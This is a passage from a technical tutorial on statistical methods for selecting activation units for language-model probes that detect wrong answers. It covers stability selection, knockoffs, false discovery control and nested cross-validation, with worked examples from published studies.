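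With the near-copies above and λ₁ = 0.2, the Lasso gives weights of 0.31 and 0. The elastic net with λ₂ = 0.5 gives 0.14 and 0.10, so a small change in the data no longer determines which unit is kept. But the list can then fill up with near-copies again. When λ₂ is very large, the weights are so small that they barely affect one another, and each becomes proportional to its unit's soft-thresholded correlation. The elastic net is therefore close to the Lasso when λ₂ is small and close to correlation screening when λ₂ is large.

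Gurnee and colleagues propose adaptive thresholding, which uses the elastic net repeatedly. It trains a logistic probe with L1 and L2 penalties, keeps the units with the largest absolute weights, retrains on those and cuts again. Halving the number of units each time reduces 1,024 units to one after ten cuts and produces a probe at each size along the way. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the method for comparing probes across a wide range of k, the number of units a probe uses.

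Retraining between rounds helps when two units are near-copies and split the weight between them. If the procedure drops one, the other takes over its share in the next round and is less likely to be dropped too. But the procedure can't bring back a discarded unit, and it makes its first cuts when it has the most weights to estimate from the same few labels. It is therefore safer to remove only a small fraction of the units in the first round.

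### Exact best-subset search

Best-subset selection drops the L1 penalty and searches for the k units that give the lowest training loss. Hastie and colleagues note that statisticians long considered this infeasible beyond about 30 variables. Newer optimisation methods can handle hundreds or thousands by ruling out large groups of subsets at once. In one run with 500 examples and 100 variables, a commercial solver found the best eight variables in about three minutes, out of 186 billion possible subsets. Most problems of that size took an hour or more. With 1,000 variables and a limit of three minutes per k, the solver proved its answer optimal for fewer than two of the 50 values of k, on average.

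Gurnee and colleagues used a similar method, optimal sparse probing, which finds the best k-neuron support vector machine. To limit computation, they first narrowed each layer to 50 neurons by mean difference and stopped each search after 60 seconds. Searches for larger k often reached this limit. Any proof of optimality therefore applies only to those 50 neurons and the chosen strength of the L2 penalty.

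An exact search also isn't necessarily desirable when labels are scarce. The subset with the lowest training loss is chosen from an enormous number of candidates, so its low loss is partly luck, and the method doesn't shrink the weights to compensate. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues, best-subset selection predicted better than the Lasso when the signal was strong and worse when it was weak. With 1,000 variables and 50 or 100 examples, they found no general reason to prefer best-subset selection at any signal strength they tried, although a longer time limit might have improved its results. They consider it typical for predictions from noisy observational data to explain 20 per cent of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 between prediction and label. Many probes for wrong answers may well be in this range.

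### Stability selection

Stability selection accepts that a single Lasso fit is unreliable and counts how often each unit survives. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's procedure has three steps:

1. Draw half of the labelled examples at random, without replacement, and run the Lasso on them.
2. Repeat this about 100 times and record the share of runs that select each unit.
3. Keep the units whose share is at least a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

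If V is the number of useless units kept, then under two assumptions its expected value satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)d),

where q is the average number of units that the Lasso selects from a half-sample, counting every unit selected at any of the penalties tried. With 4,096 units and π = 0.9, the bound is 1 when q is 57. A researcher can therefore let in the first 57 units on each half-sample and expect at most one useless unit in the final list. This replaces the choice of λ with a choice of how many errors to tolerate, and doesn't require knowing how noisy the labels are.

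One assumption is that the Lasso does no worse than random guessing, which is mild. The other is that the useless units are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the Lasso is equally likely to select any of them, alone or in combination. Activations almost certainly violate this, because a useless unit correlated with a relevant one is more likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the bound held up well on real data anyway. A variant in *Variable selection with error control* (2011) runs the selection on both halves of each split. Its bounds need neither assumption, as *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) points out, but they limit how many of the units kept are ones a single run would rarely select, which is not quite the same as limiting how many are useless.

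On the vitamin data, the first four genes that stability selection chose were all genuine. The randomised Lasso adds more randomness by multiplying each variable's penalty by a random factor in every run, so an irrelevant variable correlated with relevant ones doesn't always have the same advantage. With this change, stability selection ranked all six genuine genes above every shuffled one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the randomised version can recover the true set of variables, apart from those with very small weights, in some cases where the irrepresentable condition fails.

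Halving the data is a serious drawback when labels are scarce. With 60 labelled examples, each run uses 30 and can select at most 30 units. With ten positives, each run has about five. Sampling the classes separately prevents any run from getting only one positive or none.

A selection threshold can also exclude near-copies. If the Lasso selects one of two near-copies in every run, but each only about half the time, both fall below a threshold of 0.6. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which looks for neurons associated with invented references, reduces this risk by using the elastic net in each run, which tends to select correlated neurons together. It keeps neurons selected in more than 60 per cent of 20 runs. With so few runs, a neuron's measured share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a neuron near the threshold could be kept or dropped by chance. Another remedy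 for near-copies, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann's definition allows, is to group them beforehand and count how often the Lasso selects at least one member of each group.

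## Combining the three rankings to detect wrong answers

Correlation, mutual information and the Lasso each miss some useful units, so a researcher may want to keep the top units from all three. Liu and colleagues did this in 2024 to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They tested Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which are now several generations old. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions about a given passage (CoQA), translation from French (WMT 2014) and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU).

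### The inputs

For the two LLaMA models, each answer has 8,192 middle-layer units, from the last tokens of the question and the answer, and 20 scores based on the model's output probabilities. Liu and colleagues calculated ten of the scores over the answer: the maximum, minimum, average and standard deviation of the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities; the same four statistics for the negative log-probability of the answer's tokens; and the average and standard deviation of those tokens' probabilities. They calculated the same ten over the question.

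An MMLU answer is a single letter, so the only features were the 4,096 units at that letter and five scores: the sorted probabilities of the four options and their entropy.

The units from the question seem unnecessary, since adding them to the units from the answer hardly changed the results in a separate comparison. With few labels, leaving them out would halve the number of units that could rank highly by chance.

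### A union of three lists

Liu and colleagues kept the top 100 units from each of the three rankings and always included the probability scores, which gave the classifier up to 320 inputs.

There are fewer distinct inputs if some units appear on several lists, but the paper doesn't report the overlap. The correlation and mutual information lists probably share many units, at least if activations are roughly normal. The Lasso list should differ more, because Lasso leaves out units that nearly duplicate ones it keeps.

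The union of the three lists leaves out few useful units. Suppose 20 units are useful and each list contains 15 of them. If the lists missed units independently, the union would contain 19.7 useful units on average. Keeping only units on at least two lists would leave 16.9, and keeping only units on all three would leave 8.4. But all three rankings use the same labels, so a useful unit that looks weak in one ranking by chance will often look weak in the others, and the union would contain between 15 and 20 useful units. It would also include up to 255 useless units, 85 from each list.

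*AggTruth* (2025), a method for detecting answers that a source text doesn't support, uses similar rankings as alternatives instead of merging them. It selects attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, by Lasso or by rank correlation with the label. A third option adds a column of random numbers to the data and keeps the heads that do better than that column in a logistic regression. One random column is a weak test because about half of all useless inputs would beat it. Repeating the test with new random columns makes it stricter.

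### Why a random forest benefits from a shorter list

The classifier was a random forest of 150 decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the labelled answers. At every split, the tree drew 45 inputs at random and used the input and threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Trees could be up to eight splits deep.

Because each split considers only 45 inputs, useless inputs can crowd out useful ones. If 20 of the 8,212 inputs are useful, the chance that a split considers at least one of them is

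1 − (8192 choose 45) / (8212 choose 45) ≈ 10 per cent.

If selection cuts the list to 320 inputs and keeps all 20 useful ones, the chance that a tree can make its first split on a useful input rises to about 96 per cent. That is about 143 of the 150 trees, compared with about 16 without selection. The 20 useful inputs might be the probability scores themselves, in which case giving the forest all 8,192 units without selection could make it worse than a forest that uses only the scores.

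A useful unit must also score higher than the other candidates. Suppose there are 400 labels and the useless units are independent of one another. The best of 45 useless units drawn from the full set would typically have a chance correlation of about 0.12 with the label. After selection, this correlation rises to about 0.17, because the remaining useless units are those that ranked highest among thousands. The benefit is therefore smaller than the rise from 10 to 96 per cent suggests.

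Each split could instead consider more inputs. Considering about 1,200 per split would also give a 96 per cent chance of including a useful one among 8,212, and the best useless input at the first split would again reach a correlation of about 0.17. The difference is larger further down the tree, where a split may have only a dozen answers left to separate. With so few answers, the best of 1,200 useless inputs would typically reach a correlation of 0.84 by chance, compared with 0.68 for the best of 45.

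A linear probe doesn't draw candidates at random, so this particular advantage of selection doesn't apply to it.

### What the activations added

The table gives the AUROC of a forest trained on the probability scores alone, then the AUROC of one trained on both the scores and the selected units.

| Dataset | Gemma-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.866 → 0.882 | 0.811 → 0.897 | 0.861 → 0.874 |
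| CoQA | 0.737 → 0.762 | 0.667 → 0.807 | 0.737 → 0.769 |
| WMT 2014 | 0.829 → 0.855 | 0.724 → 0.779 | 0.724 → 0.745 |
| MMLU | 0.776 → 0.833 | 0.698 → 0.719 | 0.793 → 0.830 |

Adding the selected units helped in all 12 cases, with a median gain of 0.029. Some of this gain could come from the settings, because the forest on scores alone was smaller, with 100 trees at most four splits deep. On the two question-answering datasets, the gain was by far the largest for LLaMA2-7B, whose output probabilities were the least informative. Its best single score had an AUROC of 0.773 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.862 for Gemma-7B and 0.853 for LLaMA3-8B.

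The activations can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. When Gemma-7B processed LLaMA2-7B's TriviaQA answers, a forest using Gemma's units and probability scores reached 0.925, better than the 0.897 from LLaMA2-7B's own. The forest may therefore rely partly on information stored in Gemma that is relevant to the question, and not only on signs of uncertainty in the model that answered.

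Much of the gain disappeared when the training and test questions came from different datasets. Liu and colleagues trained on CoQA and tested on TriviaQA, and vice versa. The AUROC of the forest with activations fell by 0.011 to 0.044. For LLaMA2-7B, it stayed well above that of the forest trained on scores alone, but for the other two models the difference shrank to at most 0.011. For those two models, the forest with activations also did about as well as the best single probability score, which needs no training. Training on some MMLU subjects and testing on others lowered the AUROC by at most 0.025.

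### The missing comparisons

These results don't show that selecting units helped, because Liu and colleagues report no results for a forest on all 8,212 inputs, a forest on just one of the three lists, or a linear probe on all the units. The gains in the table come from adding activations, and a classifier without selection might have gained as much or more. Liu and colleagues also don't say whether they used only the training answers to compute the rankings. If they also used the test answers, that could have inflated the AUROC.

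Labels were also not especially scarce. For TriviaQA, the researchers set aside 2,000 answers for testing and trained on the rest of a large dataset, probably many thousands of answers, although they gave limited training samples as their reason for selecting features. MMLU may have been closer to the low-label case. If its validation questions were the training set, the forest had about 1,500 labels for 4,101 inputs.

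In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on all the units in a layer. With about 5,200 labelled TriviaQA answers from the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, the forest for the best layer had an AUROC of 0.647, while a forest trained on summary features reached 0.835. To get these features, they applied the model's output step to each intermediate layer and recorded, for example, the entropy of the resulting probabilities. The summary features beat the raw units in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

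We would expect this if useless units crowd out useful ones in a forest, but the summary features may just contain more information. The gap between 0.647 and the 0.897 in the 2024 paper is even harder to interpret, because *LLM Microscope* read the first token of the answer instead of the last, graded answers differently and didn't add probability scores to the units.

### Uncertainty probes in 2025 and 2026

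The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts uncertainty methods by the part of the model's computation they use: the updates to the residual stream, the hidden state, the token probabilities or the meanings of the answers. The model computes token probabilities from its final hidden state, so that state contains at least as much information as the probabilities do. Extracting that information requires labels, but recent work suggests that a plain linear probe on all the units often needs surprisingly few.

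*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It compared 19 kinds of input under the same conditions, using five models and seven datasets. Each dataset had roughly 1,000 answers, a fifth of them for testing. A linear probe on every unit of the last layer, at the last token of the answer, had an average AUROC of 0.819. Joining all layers into one long vector added many more units but gave only 0.809. Averaging the hidden states over tokens and layers gave 0.828, the highest of all 19. With Qwen-3-8B, the last-token probe improved only modestly beyond 128 to 256 labels, even though it had thousands of weights. Training stopped when validation AUROC stopped improving, which limits the weights much as an L2 penalty does.

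In the same study, small neural networks improved probes on weak inputs but helped little on hidden states. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) found that logistic regression on its attention-head features did as well as boosted decision trees. If nonlinear classifiers also add little for selected units, the forest's ability to use a high-or-low response may matter little in practice.

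Some recent probes still reduce the number of inputs. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) uses logistic regression with an L1 penalty because many units may be irrelevant to uncertainty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies PCA to 24,576 units per answer and uses an L2 penalty, instead of choosing units. It sets the number of components by cross-validation on training and validation questions, keeping answers to the same question together so that near-identical examples don't appear on both sides of a split.

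*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) used sparse linear regression. Its main method models each layer as a function of the previous one and uses the deviations to detect wrong answers. On MMLU, a sparse probe on raw hidden units came within 0.001 AUROC of the best version of this method for all four models. As in the 2024 results, how much the activations helped depended on how well the output probabilities already detected wrong answers. Compared with the probability of the chosen answer, the raw units raised AUROC from 0.650 to 0.829 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.809 to 0.811 for Llama-3.1-8B.

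Sparse probes can work even if no single input is very informative. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) correlated each of 24,576 sparse autoencoder latents from GPT-2, a small older model, with whether the answer was correct. Only 307 correlations were statistically significant. The largest was 0.238, so no single latent explained as much as 6 per cent of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained more than 35 per cent. The latents came from a middle layer and the best probe used a later one, which may explain part of the gap.

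The 2024 transfer tests were fairly mild, since training and test data always had the same format. Srey and colleagues also transferred probes between question answering, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. For Qwen-3-8B, the linear probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.792 on a new dataset of the same format but only 0.603 on a different format. A probe on three numbers, the output entropy and two measures of how much the hidden state varies across layers, still had an AUROC of 0.746 on a different format. A short list of inputs can therefore transfer well, but these three are computed from the whole hidden state, so a short list of individual units might not transfer well.

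Label quality is another concern with the 2024 results, which used word overlap to grade answers in the question-answering datasets. Srey and colleagues tested word-overlap labels with a stricter cut-off against a human reader's judgement of 100 answers per dataset. The labels matched the reader's judgement on 85 per cent of TriviaQA answers and 56 per cent of answers to science questions. A language model's grades matched it on 98 and 94 per cent, respectively.

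If 15 per cent of the labels in a balanced dataset are wrong at random, every unit's expected correlation with the label shrinks by 30 per cent, and finding a given unit takes about twice as many labels. Errors from grading by word overlap aren't random, however, and can depend on the length of the answer, which could push units that track length up all three rankings.

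## How selection overfits and how to test it fairly

Correlation, mutual information and the Lasso all compare thousands of units with the same few labels, so some uninformative units fit those labels by chance. These units may rank near the top and inflate the probe's measured accuracy.

### How well useless units can score

Suppose there are 100 labelled answers and 4,096 independent units, none of which carries any information about the label. Each unit's correlation with the label then differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√n, or 0.1. The largest of 4,096 such correlations will be much bigger than that. The t-distribution gives these typical sizes, ignoring sign:

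| Labelled examples | Largest chance correlation | Hundredth largest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

With 100 labels, about 205 of the useless units would pass an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level. If a researcher standardises the top 100, flips the sign of those with negative correlations and adds them up, the sum classifies more than 99 per cent of the 100 answers correctly.

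Real units are correlated with each other, so there are fewer independent chances for one to match the labels by accident, and the largest chance correlation is usually somewhat lower than it would be if they were independent. But when one unit does match by chance, its near-copies tend to match too, so a whole cluster of useless units may rank at the top.

### Why the winners' scores are exaggerated

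Selection also inflates the scores of informative units, because a unit is more likely to be chosen when sampling error raises its score. If a unit's true correlation with the label is 0.2 and there are 100 labels, it needs a sample correlation of about 0.22 to make the top 100, which happens in roughly 40 per cent of samples. When it is selected, its sample correlation averages 0.29. The useless units in the top 100 average 0.26, so their scores are similar to the informative unit's.

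Mutual information has the same problem. So do Lasso weights, although the shrinkage towards zero offsets some of the exaggeration.

A fair score requires labels that were not used to choose the units. A researcher can rank the units on half of the examples and recompute the top units' correlations on the other half, where those of the useless units fall towards zero. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, divided 14,042 exam questions in this way. They chose sparse autoencoder latents on one half, measured the effect of suppressing them on the other, and then tested the same latents on another set of questions without choosing again. Few researchers have that many labels, and halving a set of 100 raises the largest chance correlation in the half used for ranking from 0.37 to 0.51.

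### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how strong a correlation can arise by chance in the researcher's own data. She shuffles the labels among the examples, which breaks any real link to the units but leaves the correlations among the units intact. She then recomputes all 4,096 correlations, records the largest, and repeats the whole procedure perhaps 1,000 times. A unit passes if its real correlation exceeds 95 per cent of the recorded maxima.

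If no unit carries any information, the chance that at least one passes is 5 per cent. In the example with 100 labels, the cut-off is a correlation of about 0.42. A unit with a true correlation of 0.4 would pass only about 40 per cent of the time, and one with a true correlation of 0.2 about 1 per cent.

The same idea works for a whole procedure. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe to predict whether Llama 3.3 70B would reply with a clarifying question to each of 100 prompts involving a conflict of values. Its inputs were 8,192 units of the residual stream, taken just before the model began its reply. To see how well the procedure scored on meaningless labels, the study shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, 200 times per layer. From layer 16 onward, the probe trained on the real labels scored higher than all 200 shuffled runs.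 The p-value is (0 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.005, the lowest that 200 shuffles can give.

This test shows that the activations predict the label, but not which units are responsible or why. A probe on a much smaller model, which had not written any of the replies, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the two classes' accuracies) of 0.72, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for probes on the large model's later layers. Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and the small model's activations reflect that too.

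### False discovery control

Someone looking for candidate units can usually tolerate a few mistakes. The false discovery rate is the expected share of useless units among those selected. The standard way to control it, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of all d units from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

p(i) ≤ i × q/d.

It then keeps the first i units. If the p-values are independent, or positively dependent in a certain sense, the false discovery rate is at most q. That rate is an average over repeated studies, so any single list may contain a larger share of useless units.

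With 4,096 units, 100 labels and q = 0.1, keeping ten units requires the tenth-strongest to have a correlation of at least 0.36. This cut-off is slightly lower than the permutation test's, and it falls further if many units have strong signal.

Patel and colleagues marked a latent as significant if its p-value was below 0.05 and it was more active in the uncertain or incorrect group, without correcting for the number of latents tested. About 1 in 40 useless latents would pass, at least among those active often enough to test, and the autoencoder for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 latents. Measuring the selected latents' combined effect on the held-out half keeps selection from inflating that effect, but it doesn't show that each latent belongs in the selection.

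### Knockoffs

In a screening test, a unit counts as a true discovery if it is related to the label in any way, even if it only duplicates other units. Knockoffs are stricter, because the unit must help predict the label when the values of all the other units are known. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to autoencoder latents.

The method generates an artificial copy of each unit without looking at the labels. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real units do, and each copy has the same correlation with every other real unit as its original does. The selection then works as follows:

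1. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all the units and copies together.
2. For each unit, compute W, the absolute weight of the unit minus the absolute weight of its copy.
3. Find the smallest threshold τ for which (1 + the number of units with W ≤ −τ) / (the number with W ≥ τ) is at most q, and keep the units with W ≥ τ.

A useless unit is equally likely to score higher than its copy, which gives a positive value, or lower, which gives a negative one. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values belong to useless units. If the copies come from the right distribution, the false discovery rate is at most q, however the units are correlated.

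Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 most active latents in a layer of Pythia-70M at q = 0.1, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. If the guarantee holds, at most about 13 of these should be useless. But the guarantee is only approximate, because Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, and latents that are zero on most examples are far from normal. A latent can also fail because its signal is weak or overlaps with that of others, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 383 latents are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow.

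With q = 0.1, knockoffs keep either no units or at least ten, because the numerator in step 3 is at least 1. With only 100 labels, they may well keep none. Enkhbayar needed more examples than latents to estimate the correlations between latents, but that estimate doesn't use labels, so the extra examples could be unlabelled prompts.

Stability selection, described with the Lasso, limits the expected number of useless units selected, rather than their share among those selected. None of these methods guarantees anything about accuracy, so they are mainly useful for making claims about particular units.

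### Accuracy estimates that include the luck

Held-out examples can't reliably expose overfitting if they were also used to choose the units. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman demonstrate this in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). They generated 50 examples in two equal classes, with 5,000 predictors of pure noise, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50 per cent. They chose the 100 predictors most correlated with the labels across all 50 examples, then cross-validated a classifier on those 100, which gave an estimated error of about 3 per cent.

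The mistake is easy to miss because the classifier never trained on the examples it was tested on. But each predictor was chosen partly because it matched the labels of those test examples. Its chance match with the labels therefore holds in the test fold too, which inflates the classifier's test score.

The effect on a probe can be just as large. Suppose we again have 4,096 useless units, choose the top 100 using all the labelled answers, and cross-validate a probe that adds them up with signs learned from the training folds. By the approximation used above, the probe's apparent accuracy is more than 99 per cent with 100 labels, 90 per cent with 400, 80 per cent with 1,000 and 60 per cent with 10,000. Correlated units would usually inflate it less. Stanford University's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* warn against the same procedure with 200 people, 1,000 gene measurements and the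 20 most significant genes. If those genes were independent noise, the same calculation would give an apparent accuracy of about 80 per cent.

This is why it matters that Liu and colleagues don't say which answers they used for their three rankings. Their large datasets would reduce any such bias but wouldn't remove it.

Running the whole procedure on shuffled labels is a good way to check whether the test samples influenced which units were selected. With balanced shuffled labels, accuracy averages 50 per cent if selection uses only the training samples, but is far higher if selection uses all the data.

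### The same mistake in gene studies

Researchers who classified tumours by gene activity encountered this problem long before anyone probed a language model. Around 2000, several groups reported classifiers that used two or three genes and made almost no errors. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) re-examined two of the datasets, which had 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes and 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes.

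With forward selection on all the samples, three genes gave a cross-validated error of 6.5 per cent for colon cancer and zero for leukaemia. Repeating the selection inside each training fold raised the errors to about 15 and 5 per cent. Each dataset was also split at random into training and test samples 50 times, using a support vector machine with recursive elimination. Tenfold cross-validation with the selection inside the folds gave an error close to that on the untouched test samples.

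They also found that selecting genes barely improved the support vector machine's accuracy, which was about as high with 64 genes as with thousands.

McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, applied the same method to data from a well-known breast cancer study. The data covered 5,422 genes in 78 patients, 34 of whom developed distant metastases within five years. The table gives some of their error rates.

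| Genes kept | Error, genes chosen once on all patients | Error, genes chosen again in each fold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 256 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 1,024 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 5,422 (all) | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In the first column, using 64 genes appears to reduce the error from 37 to 10 per cent, but most of that improvement disappears in the second column. The columns match in the last row because keeping every gene involves no selection.

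Picking the lowest error in the second column still gives too optimistic an estimate. McLachlan and colleagues therefore added another layer of cross-validation, which chose the number of genes separately within each training fold. The estimated error rose from 0.29 to 0.37, the same as with all the genes and not much better than the 0.44 from predicting a good outcome for everyone. In a larger set of 240 patients, the same correction raised the lowest error only from 0.26 to 0.28.

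The original breast cancer study published a list of 70 genes ranked by correlation with outcome. A classifier on those 70 had a cross-validated error of 0.23, but choosing the top 70 again in each fold raised it to 0.32. McLachlan and colleagues point out that this correction is impossible with data on only the 70 selected genes. A researcher who saves activations to disk should therefore keep all the units, because a file with only the top 100 doesn't allow a fair test on the same examples.

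### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to treat every choice as part of training. For a probe on selected units, the procedure is:

1. Divide the labelled examples into five outer folds, keeping related examples together.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the other four into inner folds.
3. For every combination of layer, k and penalty under consideration, and for each inner fold in turn, use only the remaining inner folds to compute means and standard deviations, rank the units and train a probe on the top k. Score that probe on the inner fold left out.
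4. Choose the combination with the best average inner score.
5. With that combination, standardise, rank and train again on all four outer folds.
6. Score the outer fold that was set aside, once.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for each outer fold and average the five scores.

With four layers, five values of k, three penalties and five inner folds, this takes 5 × (60 × 5 + 1) = 1,505 training runs. Small linear probes train quickly, so the total compute is modest.

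The selected units will usually differ across the five outer folds, and sometimes the layers will too, so the result estimates the accuracy of the whole procedure, not of one particular list of units. For the final probe, the researcher runs steps 2 to 5 on all the labelled examples. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) similarly ranks genes afresh in each of 15 training folds, describes the score as a test of the selection procedure, and reports how often each gene was selected.

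Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gives a full example of fair testing for a probe, although it reduces the units by PCA instead of selecting them. The probe uses the 2,560 units at the last token of the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B will solve a programming task. In each of 50 random splits of 444 tasks, Di Cicco chose the layer and the penalty by cross-validation within the training tasks, retrained the probe, and scored it once on the test tasks. The average AUROC was 0.881. Cross-validation chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and five other layers in the rest.

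Ordinary cross-validation is a fair way to make a choice when the test samples play no part in it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses nested cross-validation to choose among eight penalties when it tests a probe on the task it was trained on. For probes tested only on other tasks, it chooses the penalty by ordinary cross-validation on all the questions from the training task.

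### Preprocessing without labels

Many researchers standardise the activations or run PCA on the whole dataset before splitting it, because these steps don't use the labels. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman approve of this in their textbook, and give the example of keeping the 1,000 predictors with the highest variance before starting cross-validation.

Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that preprocessing without labels can also bias the cross-validation estimate. In their main simulation, they selected the features with the highest variance across the training and validation examples combined, then fitted a linear regression. The validation error differed from the error on new examples, in some settings by a large amount. The bias can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on the data, the preprocessing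 and the classifier. They also reviewed 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation to test predictions, and found that in seven the whole dataset had been preprocessed first.

The bias arises because preprocessing adapts to the validation examples but can't adapt to future ones. Suppose one validation answer has an extreme activation on some unit. This raises the unit's variance, and the unit may be selected for that reason alone. The validation set then contains an outlier on a selected unit more often than new data would.

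For a probe, the bias from standardising is probably small, since removing one fold changes most means and standard deviations only slightly. It is also easy to avoid by fitting every transformation on the training folds and then applying it to the test fold, as *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does. Scikit-learn's pipelines do this automatically. PCA on thousands of unlabelled prompts is also fair if they include none of the test examples.

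### Related prompts on both sides of a split

Arlot and Celisse (2010) explain in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* that cross-validation works because the test examples are independent of the training examples. Probing datasets often violate this. Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to each of 40 questions and labels each one right or wrong. If she splits the 400 answers at random, the training set will include other answers to nearly every question in the test set. The model tends to get a given question either mostly right or mostly wrong, so a probe can score well by recognising the question. It would do much worse on new questions.

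The solution is to assign whole questions to folds. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) applies this to AI agents that call software tools by keeping all the records of a task in one fold, including those from different steps and experimental conditions. The study had 1,027 training records from three models, but only 96 tasks to divide among the folds. The number of tasks is a better measure of the independent evidence than the number of records.

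Both texts in a contrasting pair, such as an honest and a deceptive version of the same text, also belong in the same fold. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps them together. Di Cicco avoided the problem by using a single attempt per task.

Permutation tests also need to account for answers being grouped by question. If the ten answers to a question usually share a label, shuffling the labels one by one destroys that pattern and underestimates how well a probe can score by chance. Shuffling the labels between questions in blocks of ten preserves the pattern. This can also reveal a split that puts answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, because a probe that recognises questions would still beat 50 per cent on the shuffled labels.

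### Choosing the layer or k on the test data

Even if every ranking takes place inside the training folds, a researcher who compares many versions of a probe and reports the best one has tuned on the test data. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the effect on gene data with shuffled labels. They tried 124 classifiers, which differed in method, number of genes and ranking statistic, and cross-validated each one properly. The lowest error among the 124 had a median of 41 per cent on the prostate cancer data and 31 per cent on the colon data. (The second figure is less surprising than it looks, since always predicting a tumour in the colon data is wrong only 35 per cent of the time.)

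When choosing a layer, the bias depends mostly on the size of the test set. Suppose 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent and their test errors have a correlation of 0.9. The best layer's measured accuracy would typically be about 4 percentage points too high with 50 test examples, but less than 1 point too high with 2,000. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured the bias by comparing the peak accuracy over 12 layers with the accuracy of a layer chosen on the other folds. The difference ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 across tasks. Di Cicco found neighbouring layers so similar that choosing among them made almost no difference.

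Choosing a cut-off or a prompt can also overfit. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) tested methods that detect whether a sentence concerns environmental, social or governance matters. For one method, choosing the best cut-off on the 500 test sentences instead of on validation data raised accuracy by 0.013 on average and by 0.038 in the worst case. AUROC avoids this leak because it needs no cut-off. Hazenoot and colleagues also trained their linear probes with nested cross-validation, but this couldn't correct for their choice of prompt wording, which they had already made by comparing cross-validated accuracy on all 2,000 sentences.

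### Fair tests with few labels

A fair estimate may still be too imprecise to be useful. If a probe classifies 40 of 50 test answers correctly, the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. For an AUROC of 0.8 on 25 positives and 25 negatives, the interval is roughly 0.68 to 0.92. If only five of the 50 are positive, it widens to about 0.56 to 1. With larger samples, Hazenoot and colleagues report intervals of at most about ±4 percentage points for accuracy on 500 sentences, and at most ±1.6 points for probes cross-validated on 2,000.

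Comparisons are more precise if both probes classify the same answers, but 50 answers are still too few to detect a modest difference. Suppose a dense probe and a probe on selected units disagree on ten of the 50, and the probe on selected units is right on seven of them. Two equally good probes would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

*Prediction error estimation* found that when small studies select from thousands of features, error estimates from a single split are seriously biased. Leave-one-out cross-validation, tenfold cross-validation and one version of the bootstrap, which resamples the data, had the least bias. Ambroise and McLachlan preferred tenfold to leave-one-out because leave-one-out estimates vary more from sample to sample.

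Repeating cross-validation with new random splits averages out the variation caused by the splits, but not the variation caused by which examples happened to be in the dataset. Di Cicco reports an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008, with the margin calculated from the variation among 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. A standard formula for the uncertainty from sampling 444 tasks gives a margin of about ±0.035.

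Nesting has another drawback when labels are few. With 100 labels and five folds at each level, each inner probe trains on 64 examples and is scored on 16. With so few test examples, it is hard to tell whether k = 50 or k = 100 is better, so the choice is close to random, and a bad choice makes the final probe less accurate. This may explain some of the rise from 0.29 to 0.37 in the breast cancer reanalysis.

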